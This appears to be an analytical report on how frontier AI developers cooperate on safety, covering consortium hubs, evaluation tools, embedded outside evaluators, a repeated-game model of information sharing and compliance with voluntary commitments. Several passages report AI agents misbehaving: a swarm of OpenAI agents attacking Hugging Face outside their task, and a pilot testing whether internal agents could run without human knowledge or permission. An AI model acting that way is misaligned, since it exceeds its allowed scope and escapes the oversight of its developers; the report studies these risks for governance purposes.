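| 12 | 66 | 12 |

Two developers need only one agreement to cooperate directly, but two if they work through a hub. Three developers need three agreements either way. Beyond that, a hub requires fewer agreements, and the gap widens with each new developer. A seventh developer would need six new direct agreements and a thirteenth would need twelve, but each would need only one with a hub.

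A hub also costs money to run. Suppose that every agreement costs the same amount, *c*, to negotiate and maintain each year, and that the hub has yearly running costs of *H*. The hub is cheaper when the agreements it saves are worth more than its running costs:

*c* × *n*(*n* − 3)/2 > *H*

A hub requires nine fewer agreements than direct agreements between every pair of developers when there are six developers, and fifty-four fewer when there are twelve. If a hub for six developers cost $3 million a year to run, as much as the Forum's revenue in 2025, it would save money only if each direct agreement cost more than about $333,000 a year. With twelve developers and the same running costs, that figure would fall to about $56,000. This is only a rough illustration, because the Forum also produces research and guidance that separate agreements would not provide.

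The calculation assumes that every pair needs its own agreement. Six companies can instead sign a single contract, as the Forum's members did for information sharing. This reduces the paperwork, but the companies still have to settle the terms, and someone has to pass on messages and arrange changes. Some pairs may also have little to exchange. If only two companies work on a problem, the other four do not need to join their project.

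The count also doesn't include the damage when something goes wrong. If one of fifteen direct agreements breaks down, fourteen remain, but if a hub closes, all its members lose their channel at once. An attacker who breaks into the hub could also obtain secrets from every company. Members can reduce these risks by keeping direct contacts for emergencies and limiting what the hub stores, though both precautions bring back some of the work the hub was supposed to save.

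Once a hub exists, using it can be the easiest way for even a small group of developers to cooperate. In the model-copying case that Bloomberg reported, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google went through the Forum, although three companies would need no more agreements without a hub than with one. They already had an agreement there, so they did not need to negotiate another.

### When does a group need a hub?

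Provan and Kenis give four conditions for choosing between their three forms of governance. The first three are the number of members, whether most of them trust each other or only a few do, and how far they agree on the group's goals. The fourth is how much the group needs skills that its members cannot easily supply separately, such as running a secure channel or negotiating with governments.

| Condition | Members run the group together | Lead organisation | Administrative body |
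|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | Widely shared among members | Concentrated on the leader | Moderately widespread |
| **Number of members** | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| **Agreement on goals** | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
| **Need for shared skills** | Low | Moderate | High |

Provan and Kenis expect a group to work less well when its form does not fit these conditions. For example, a large group whose members distrust each other will struggle to decide everything in joint meetings, and a separate office may only slow down a small group of close partners.

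OpenAI and Anthropic were too few to count as a network under Provan and Kenis's definition, but Provan and Kenis's reasoning still explains why the two could cooperate without a lead organisation. They had one relationship to maintain and a narrow goal. Each used its own tests, and they had little need for shared skills. They did have some outside help, as Bowman and colleagues thank Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research for helping to facilitate the exercise.

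Six developers are still few enough to meet directly, but sharing confidential information requires lawyers, security staff and experts in subjects such as biology. This favours an administrative body such as the Frontier Model Forum. The six agree more readily on some goals, such as stopping attackers, than on others. Meta's opposition to industry-wide coordination on safety standards suggests that a group of this size could more easily run a warning system than set rules for releasing models.

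A lead organisation is a poor fit for these six companies, although it would suit a group of their size. If one company led, the other five would have to trust that competitor more than they trust each other, which is much harder than trusting a leader that does a different kind of work.

Twelve or more developers would find it difficult to run everything together, so an administrative body again seems the best choice. But an administrative body needs moderately high agreement on goals, and a group this large might include companies from several countries with different views on how dangerous their models are. None of the three forms suits a large group that needs many shared skills but has little trust or agreement. A group like this could limit itself to a task that everyone supports, such as maintaining a public test, or start with fewer members.

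These conditions are only a guide. Provan and Kenis proposed them for other researchers to test, and a group of seven developers cannot tell from terms such as "few" and "moderate" whether it meets them. Later studies have not settled whether the conditions hold, and *Modes of network governance revisited* called for more testing. The argument for a hub among AI developers therefore depends more on the tasks they want to do than on proven thresholds.

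### Which tasks need someone in the middle?

Two companies can warn each other about an attack, exchange safety methods or run their tests on each other's released models. Each knows what the other has contributed and can stop if the exchange becomes one-sided. Members of a larger group can also do some of this in pairs, if the other members do not need the results.

Comparable tests are harder to arrange without a hub. Someone has to choose the questions, run them under the same conditions and check the grading. A developer that did this would see the questions before its rivals, whereas a neutral hub can keep them secret from every company. The hub will still have to choose software that works fairly with every model, which was a problem for Anthropic even with two companies.

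Anonymous incident reports require an intermediary, because a company that receives a report directly from another knows who sent it. A hub can remove the sender's name, but each recipient can still narrow the source to two companies in a group of three, or five in a group of six, and technical details may still identify the sender. The hub can protect senders better by combining several incidents and reporting the pattern, such as a fault that appeared at three companies in the same month.

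A hub also makes it easier for cooperation to continue when staff leave. Besides Hobbhahn, Bowman and colleagues thank three people at OpenAI for facilitating the 2025 exercise. Cooperation that depends on a few enthusiastic employees can stop if they change jobs or their managers give them other work. An administrative body can also lose staff, but it has a duty to replace them and can keep the records, contacts and test software for their successors. A developer acting as lead organisation could do the same, though it might move those staff to its own product before a launch.

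## How does an organisation gain influence over rivals it cannot command?

An organisation can influence rivals it cannot command by publishing a template they copy, giving away tools they come to depend on, or building expertise they lack. It can also control access to something they want, or run the secretariat that sets a group's agenda and writes its drafts. Both neutral bodies and competitors use these methods. In September 2026 Anthropic tried to lead its rivals by example when it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

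### Leading organisations that are free to refuse

Researchers use the term "orchestration" for leading organisations that one cannot command. Dhanaraj and Parkhe (2006), in *Orchestrating Innovation Networks*, study one kind of lead organisation, the hub firm, a company whose resources and central position allow it to lead others it does not own. A hub firm has to help knowledge move between members, make sure they share fairly in the gains, and keep the network stable.

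A company will hold back what it knows if it expects a partner to take the profit, and it may leave if it keeps sharing and gets nothing back. Dhanaraj and Parkhe therefore recommend trust, fair procedures and joint ownership of shared work. Their argument is theoretical and concerns firms that develop products together. The main benefit of a safety consortium is preventing accidents, and that benefit is harder to measure and divide than profit.

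An organisation can also lead through an intermediary. *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl, 2015) examines bodies such as United Nations agencies, which often cannot give orders to the governments or companies they want to influence. Instead, the agency supports a group, such as a non-profit, that shares its aims and can reach them. It may offer money, information or public endorsement, but the intermediary is free to decline. For example, a government with no power to inspect AI developers could support an independent evaluator that the developers already give access to.

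### Publishing a template

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, a type of document that the Frontier Model Forum calls a frontier AI framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea that year. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it hoped the document would "serve as a prototype for other companies".

A template spreads because copying it is easier than writing a policy from scratch. Once one company has a written policy, employees, journalists and officials can also compare other companies with it and ask those without a policy why they have none.

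Twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Fewer companies adopted the parts that could keep a product off the market. All twelve policies describe safeguards for models in use, but only nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Seven include plans to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, without which a dangerous model can look safe.

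Anthropic's example does not fully explain why other companies published safety policies. OpenAI published its policy in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The other nine companies published theirs after the AI Seoul Summit later that month, where sixteen companies promised to write one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies that had made the promise, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, as still having no published policy in December 2025.

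Legislators then took up the idea of published safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for such laws. A template can therefore spread to companies that would never have copied it from a competitor, but only a legislature can make them follow it.

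A template's weakness is that its author can loosen it. Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and promised to define the fourth level by the time the company reached the third. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without defining the fourth level in the detail it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

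Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development. It said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments a company will not follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A company that adopted a policy mainly to keep up with Anthropic has less reason to be strict once Anthropic relaxes its own.

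### Giving away tools

The UK AI Security Institute gained influence by giving away software. In May 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it released Inspect, a framework for writing and running evaluations. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a method of scoring the answers. Inspect connects to the model and handles the rest, so the tester can run the same evaluation on models from several companies.

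Teams come to depend on a tool like Inspect gradually. A team that has written a hundred tests in Inspect would have to rewrite them to switch, and a new team has a reason to choose it because so many tests already exist. METR, for instance, moved its work to Inspect from Vivaria, its own software. The Institute's technical choices, such as how a model calls a tool or what the software records, can then become common practice without anyone voting for them.

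The design of a test can affect its results, as an unfamiliar tool format did in Anthropic's 2025 tests of OpenAI's models. A government institute has no model of its own to favour, but its testing software can still suit some models better than others.

The Institute cannot use others' dependence on Inspect to control them, because it released the software under an open licence. Anyone who dislikes a change can copy the code and maintain a separate version. A developer can also use Inspect to run an easy test, or run a hard one and keep the result private. The Institute could gain more leverage by charging for Inspect or restricting who may use it, but fewer people would then adopt it.

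### Holding scarce expertise

METR sells no product and has no legal power over AI developers. Developers listen to it because few organisations know how to test whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes, and because an outsider's judgement is more convincing than a company's own. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It accepts no payment for this work, but accepts access to models and free usage.

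In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments made over the previous six months. The money makes it less dependent on developers' generosity, though it still needs their permission to see anything confidential.

METR has used its position to criticise a company that cooperates with it closely. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the section on that risk in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk because of the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions.

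Expertise can also bring in companies that avoid other kinds of cooperation. Meta opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards, yet it joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a pilot that METR ran in early 2026 to judge whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could do this on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down.

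The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR made concessions to get them to take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that any company could have left partway through without the public finding out. METR also challenged relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions and explains that its work relies on good relationships with developers. Expertise is a limited source of influence because an evaluator that offends a company may lose access to it.

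An expert that works with several rivals is also an attractive target for hackers. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

### Controlling access

Anthropic brought together a large group of organisations, including some of its competitors, by offering access to a powerful model. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers exploit them. Anthropic lists eleven other launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks.

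The launch partners use the model for defensive security work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access and may scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic promised to share what it learns with the industry, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

By late May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organisations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that each new organisation has to meet a requirement that Anthropic sets. This is the clearest case of a developer setting terms for others, since an organisation that refuses them does not get the model.

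Anthropic's influence over its partners lasts only while its model is hard to replace. Anthropic expects similar capabilities to spread before long, and a partner that can get them elsewhere need not accept its conditions. The project also covers a narrow subject. Google and Microsoft can use Anthropic's model to repair their software without letting Anthropic influence how they train or release their own models. Neither OpenAI nor Meta was a launch partner, though the list of partners does not show whether Anthropic invited them.

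### Running the secretariat

A secretariat gains influence by writing the first draft of a document. Members' experts have other jobs, so they are more likely to amend the draft than to replace it. The staff who write it choose the questions, define the terms and decide which disagreements need a meeting.

The Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak framework illustrates how a draft can shape what members discuss. All four of its scores measure features of the attack, such as how easy it is to use. A fifth score for how quickly the company repaired the fault would also put pressure on the company. The public documents do not show who proposed the four scores or whether anyone suggested a fifth, but members commenting on the draft would tend to discuss the scores already in it.

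The Forum's staff can shape a document, but the members' board can ask for a milder version or decide not to publish. A secretariat therefore has the most influence over technical details that members care little about, and the least over rules that would delay a product.

The organisation also has to convince both its members and outsiders. In *Legitimacy Building in the Evolution of Small-Firm Multilateral Networks*, Human and Provan (2000) compared two networks of small American wood-products firms. One first persuaded its own members that cooperation was useful, then sought outside support. The other sought outside recognition first and did not survive. Two networks are too few to establish a rule, but the Forum faces a similar tension. Secrecy reassures members who want to exchange sensitive warnings, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence that the exchange makes AI safer.

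### Amodei's pledge to admit embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their assigned task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet, and he urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

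Amodei did not propose that companies stop training models. He set out three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors continuing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
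3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, with attention to how each side could verify them.

The last two steps need agreement from others, but a company can admit evaluators on its own. Anthropic committed to doing so unilaterally, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its rivals. He considered embedded evaluators the key to checking any later promise to slow down and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. A developer is more likely to slow down if someone it trusts can confirm that its competitors are doing the same.

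He also wanted companies to start setting standards together while legislators worked on new laws. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he expected this to go better with permanent evaluators, because they could check day-to-day practices in detail.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed in a post on X that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and promised that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Two rival developers had now made the same commitment without a contract or a hub, but neither had settled what an evaluator could see or publish.

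### What the two companies have done since

Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. The choice was awkward because Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic would also pay Accenture directly, whereas the non-profits with which it was discussing pilots would use their own money.

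In October Anthropic went further, giving six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. The negotiations had been difficult. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, fearing leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

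OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they did not fulfil Altman's promise. The terms he quotes from OpenAI and Apollo are narrower than those METR has at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **People and time** | Six employees | Varies: Apollo has six people for four months, and Transluce's first assessment takes six weeks |
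| **Access** | Systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, data, records and staff, depending on the assessment |
| **Limits** | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and limits on whom assessors may talk to, according to thezvi |
| **Publication** | Anthropic cannot veto findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | Varies: Apollo will publish two reports, with possible redactions; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
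| **Checking the company's own safety practices** | Included | Not part of any of the four assessments, according to thezvi |

OpenAI also agreed to a narrower first assessment than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. The assessment concentrates on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of monitoring but have not settled its scope. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them.

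Apollo also cannot publish something an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions. thezvi reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said publicly that the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide problems. Their dispute with OpenAI is a reason to treat their claims with caution, but the published terms support the complaint that Apollo has less access than an employee.

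Anthropic gives some evaluators less access than METR. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Both developers also choose their evaluators, which leaves doubts about the evaluators' independence even when they have good access.

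OpenAI has so far matched Anthropic more fully in what it has pledged than in what it has done. It may still catch up, since it describes its four agreements as a first phase and plans longer engagements.

It is also hard to tell how much of the change came from Anthropic's example. OpenAI was already under pressure after the attack on Hugging Face. ITPro also quotes the company linking the November agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies agreed to independent assessments. And before Amodei published his essay, OpenAI had admitted one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research for three weeks in July and August.

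OpenAI's terms improved after that earlier visit. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo can now discuss how redactions affect its findings. Amodei's essay may not have caused the improvement, but it gave critics a standard for judging OpenAI's offer, namely employee-like access.

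### Can a competitor lead?

Amodei believes that a developer can raise standards across the industry by competing on safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists can exert similar pressure.

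Amodei concedes that leading the market gives a company more of this kind of influence but also accelerates the whole field. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's success encourages rivals to race for more powerful AI as well as for better safety. He also considers Anthropic's own safety standards far too low, which makes the trade-off worse.

Rivals have a more practical reason to be wary. A competitor that writes the rules can favour its own methods, even unintentionally. It can define a dangerous capability in terms of tests it already runs, or require paperwork its staff have already prepared, leaving everyone else to catch up at their own expense. Companies seem to prefer to avoid this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind accepted the general idea of thresholds, but each wrote its own and gave them different names. This is only weak evidence that they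 distrusted a competitor's standard, because they may have disagreed with Anthropic on technical grounds.

The case for having a competitor lead is that it has more at stake than a neutral secretariat and may therefore invest more. The economist Mancur Olson argued more generally in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a member that gains enough from a shared benefit may pay for it even if others contribute nothing. Project Glasswing fits this pattern. Anthropic's $100 million in usage credits is more than thirty times the Frontier Model Forum's operating revenue in 2025. However, the credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, and they may turn partners into paying customers. Dhanaraj and Parkhe's hub firm likewise creates value for others partly to take a share of it.

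A competitor is well placed to start something expensive or unfamiliar, such as admitting evaluators before anyone else does, but not to judge its rivals. OpenAI is unlikely to let Anthropic's staff inspect its training runs, but it has agreed to let METR do so. METR was the only evaluator Amodei named in his September proposal. This arrangement resembles the indirect leadership that Abbott and colleagues describe, except that METR also evaluates Anthropic and had worked with OpenAI before the proposal appeared.

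METR can do this work for both companies only while each believes its secrets are safe. Reuters found in October that AI companies were worried that evaluators working inside one developer could carry proprietary information to another.

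## Can trust alone keep competitors cooperating?

Trust alone can keep two developers cooperating if they value the future enough and would soon discover any cheating. If cheating could stay hidden for longer, they need closer checks or a penalty. Research on business partnerships suggests that contracts usually support trust, although clauses that control a partner can damage goodwill. AI developers have kept some of their voluntary safety promises, but outsiders cannot check many of the others. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

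### Sharing as a repeated game

Suppose that two developers regularly find flaws that affect both their models. In each period, say three months, each company decides whether to share its findings or withhold them. What a developer gains depends on both decisions:

| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer shares** | 3 | 0 |
| **Developer withholds** | 5 | 1 |

The payoffs are in arbitrary units. A developer gains most by withholding while its rival shares, because it learns from the rival's warnings and gives nothing away. If the companies faced this choice only once, each would withhold, since withholding gives it 5 instead of 3 if its rival shares, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival withholds. Both would end up with 1, when they could have had 3 by sharing.

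In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice repeatedly, so a developer that withholds help today may lose its rival's help later. How much that loss matters to the developer depends on its discount factor, *d*, the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. If *d* is 0.8, a unit of benefit in the next period is worth 0.8 units now, and a unit in the period after that is worth 0.64.

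Assume that each developer shares until it discovers that the other has been withholding, and then never shares again. In this model, trusting a rival means sharing with no protection except the option to stop. If both companies always share, each receives 3 in every period, which has a total present value of:

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*)

Now suppose that one developer starts withholding and its rival takes *k* periods to find out. The cheat receives 5 in each of those periods and 1 in every period afterwards:

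5(1 − *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*) + *d*ᵏ/(1 − *d*)

Sharing is stable if it is worth at least as much as withholding. Multiplying both totals by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*ᵏ, which rearranges to:

*d*ᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The top of the fraction is what a developer gains in each period by cheating undetected, and the bottom is what it loses in each period once its rival finds out and stops sharing too. *d* must be at least 0.5 if discovery takes one period and at least 0.84 if it takes four, so the companies need to be much more patient when discovery is slower.

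### Penalties and faster detection

Suppose two developers have a discount factor of 0.8 and a discovery time of four periods. If each period lasts three months, each company values a gain a year away at about 41% of the same gain today. That is impatient, but perhaps not unrealistic for a company that fears falling behind.

Sharing is worth 3/0.2, or 15 units, to each developer. Withholding is worth about 14.8 units before discovery and 2.0 afterwards, a total of 16.8. Each developer therefore gains about 1.8 units by withholding, so the threat of losing its rival's help is not enough to stop it.

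A penalty could remove this gain. A developer that cheats would face the penalty only after four periods, so when deciding whether to cheat, it counts each unit of the penalty as 0.8⁴, or about 0.41 units. A penalty of *F* therefore works if 0.41*F* is at least 1.8, so *F* must be at least about 4.4. That is roughly what a developer earns from one and a half periods of mutual sharing.

Faster detection can also remove the incentive to withhold, even without a penalty. If the rival discovers the cheating after three periods instead of four, withholding is worth slightly less than the 15 units from sharing.

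| Periods before discovery | Lowest *d* at which sharing is stable | Value of withholding when *d* = 0.8 | Penalty needed when *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 9.0 | None |
| 2 | 0.71 | 12.2 | None |
| 3 | 0.79 | 14.8 | None |
| 4 | 0.84 | 16.8 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 19.8 | 18.1 |

The penalty needed to deter cheating rises quickly as detection slows, because a cheating company gains for longer and cares less about a more distant punishment. A hub with no power to punish anyone could still keep these two companies cooperating if it exposed cheating within three periods, which would require access to enough evidence. If exposure took the full three periods, a company would gain only slightly more by cooperating than by cheating.

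Goodwill can also help. If a developer cares about the harm its silence might cause, cheating might be worth only 4 units per period to it instead of 5. The condition then becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or about 0.33. With *d* at 0.8 and discovery after four periods, *d*ᵏ is 0.41, so sharing is stable without a penalty. But the developer's rival cannot see whether cheating is worth 4 or 5 to it.

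Even if sharing would be stable once it began, it may never begin. If each company expects the other to withhold forever, each does best by withholding too. Trust therefore matters most at the start, when one company has to share before seeing anything in return.

### What the model leaves out

The model has only two companies, so each knows whom to blame and can punish the other without hurting anyone else. In a group of six, any of the other five could have withheld a warning. Ending all sharing would also punish the members that behaved well. The group could exclude only the cheat, but some members may still value its warnings and prefer to let others act. A group this size needs a way to establish who broke the agreement and decide together how to respond.

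The model also treats every missed report as cheating. In practice, a lawyer may delay a warning, or an engineer may not realise that a flaw affects a rival's model. If there is a 5% chance in each period that an innocent mistake looks like cheating, cooperation will last only about 20 periods on average. The companies could agree to wait one more period before reacting, but this gives a real cheat another period of gains. With *d* at 0.8, increasing the delay from three periods to four makes sharing unstable.

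Finally, the model assumes that the companies expect the game to continue indefinitely. If they know which period will be the last, neither has a reason to share in it, because there is no later cooperation to protect. Both can predict this, so they also have no reason to share in the second-to-last period, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

An uncertain end is less damaging, but it still makes companies give less weight to the future. A 10% chance that the race ends after each period reduces a discount factor of 0.8 to 0.72. Sharing is then stable only if the companies detect cheating within two periods. AI developers may expect such an end to the race if they think whichever company first automates AI research will pull permanently ahead. Cooperation would then be weakest when the companies thought they were close to the most powerful systems.

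### Do contracts damage trust?

A penalty usually requires a written agreement, and some researchers worry that such agreements undermine trust. Malhotra and Lumineau (2011) review their reasons in *Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict*. Asking for a contract can suggest that you expect your partner to cheat. A long list of controls may also encourage people to treat honesty as a business calculation. And if a contract forces a partner to behave well, you learn little about how it would have behaved without it.

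Poppo and Zenger tested whether contracts and trust work well together in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (2002). They surveyed senior managers about how their companies bought information services. Managers tended to combine more customised contracts with closer, trust-based relationships, and the combination helped improve performance.

Zenger explains the result in WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*. A contract covers whatever the partners can specify in advance, so they need to trust each other only on the rest. Two AI developers could agree to report any serious jailbreak within a week, for example, but each would still have to trust the other to look for jailbreaks properly. Zenger also thinks contracts make companies more willing to work with new partners. This would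 help a consortium that wants to admit developers its members barely know.

The broadest evidence comes from *Revisiting the interplay between contractual and relational governance* (Cao and Lumineau, 2015), which combined 149 studies of 33,051 relationships between organisations. Contracts tended to go with more trust and stronger shared norms. Together, the three were associated with greater satisfaction, better performance and less opportunism (taking unfair advantage of a partner). The link between contracts and trust varied with the institutions around the partners, the type and length of their relationship, and how researchers measured contracts.

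These patterns do not prove that contracts create trust, because companies may both write detailed contracts and work harder to build trust in their most important relationships. *Trust and Contracts* (2020) offers better causal evidence, but on how trust affects contracts. It examines American consulting contracts before and after an event that reduced trust in different places at different times. After trust fell, contracts became more complex and covered more possible situations.

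Companies therefore seem to use contracts partly to replace trust they lack. This fits Poppo and Zenger's findings if a contract lets wary partners begin working together and trust grows later. Zenger suggests that managers often dismiss contracts because they are thinking of well-established relationships.

### Which clauses cause the damage

The effect of a contract also depends on the kinds of clauses it contains. Malhotra and Lumineau studied 102 disputes that one Western European law firm handled between 1991 and 2005, using more than 150,000 pages of records that included the contracts and the letters between the companies. They distinguished control clauses, which protect a company from a partner that might cheat, from coordination clauses, which help well-meaning partners avoid misunderstandings.

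Companies whose contracts had more control clauses trusted each other's competence more but each other's goodwill less. Overall, they were less likely to continue working together after a dispute. Coordination clauses were also associated with greater trust in competence, and they made continued cooperation more likely.

Malhotra and Lumineau describe a case from earlier research in which a hardware company was frustrated that its software supplier took so long over apparently minor changes. The two companies added a coordination clause to their next contract that explained how the whole product fitted together, so the hardware company could see how a late change affected the supplier's work. A safety consortium could similarly specify what counts as a serious flaw, whom to contact and how long a company may investigate before it warns the others. Such rules would make it easier to tell an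 honest mistake from cheating.

How partners use a contract may also matter. *Effectiveness of Contracts in Marketing Exchange Relationships*, which combines earlier studies, finds that specific contracts discourage opportunism, but heavy use of the contract makes it worse. It might therefore help to write clear rules but invoke them sparingly. However, companies may also use the contract more because a partner has already started cheating.

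Much of this research concerns buyers and suppliers. A supplier usually wants its customer to prosper, whereas an AI developer may benefit when a rival falls behind. Goodwill is probably harder to build between direct competitors, so the studies may overstate how far AI developers could rely on it. They still give a consortium good reason to begin with coordination clauses and to penalise only breaches that would otherwise benefit the member committing them.

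### How well AI companies have kept their promises

The commitments that sixteen AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 involved almost no contract, and nobody had the power to penalise a company that broke its word. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its model for dangerous behaviour. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

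Two researchers scored every company on every question and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team discussed the remaining cases. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only in July 2024 and had less time to publish evidence.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The study also gives an average of 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) The next lowest average was 34%, for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for example by offering rewards.

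The results on information sharing are the most relevant to a consortium:

- All sixteen companies belonged to a forum for sharing information, because they had all joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium.
- Nine had shared safety information with other companies.
- Seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks, in most cases the Frontier Model Forum.
- Two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

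Many more companies therefore joined a group than demonstrably shared anything through it. Companies also did well on commitments that served their own interests. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which helps advertise the models, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership may not explain the difference, because the Forum admits only companies that already have certain safety practices. All six were also among the first to sign the commitments, and early signatories generally scored higher.

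A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. For example, it may have had good security but kept the details private, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Several other companies earned points for the commitment to label AI-generated images and audio only because they made no models that produced them.

The study is therefore better evidence of what outsiders can check than of what companies do. It recommends more precise commitments and suggests that companies report progress within about six months of signing. In the repeated game, regular reports of this kind would shorten the time before discovery if someone could confirm them. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, but it includes independent assessments.

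Companies' own safety policies leave similar gaps. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these policies on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without inventing new methods.

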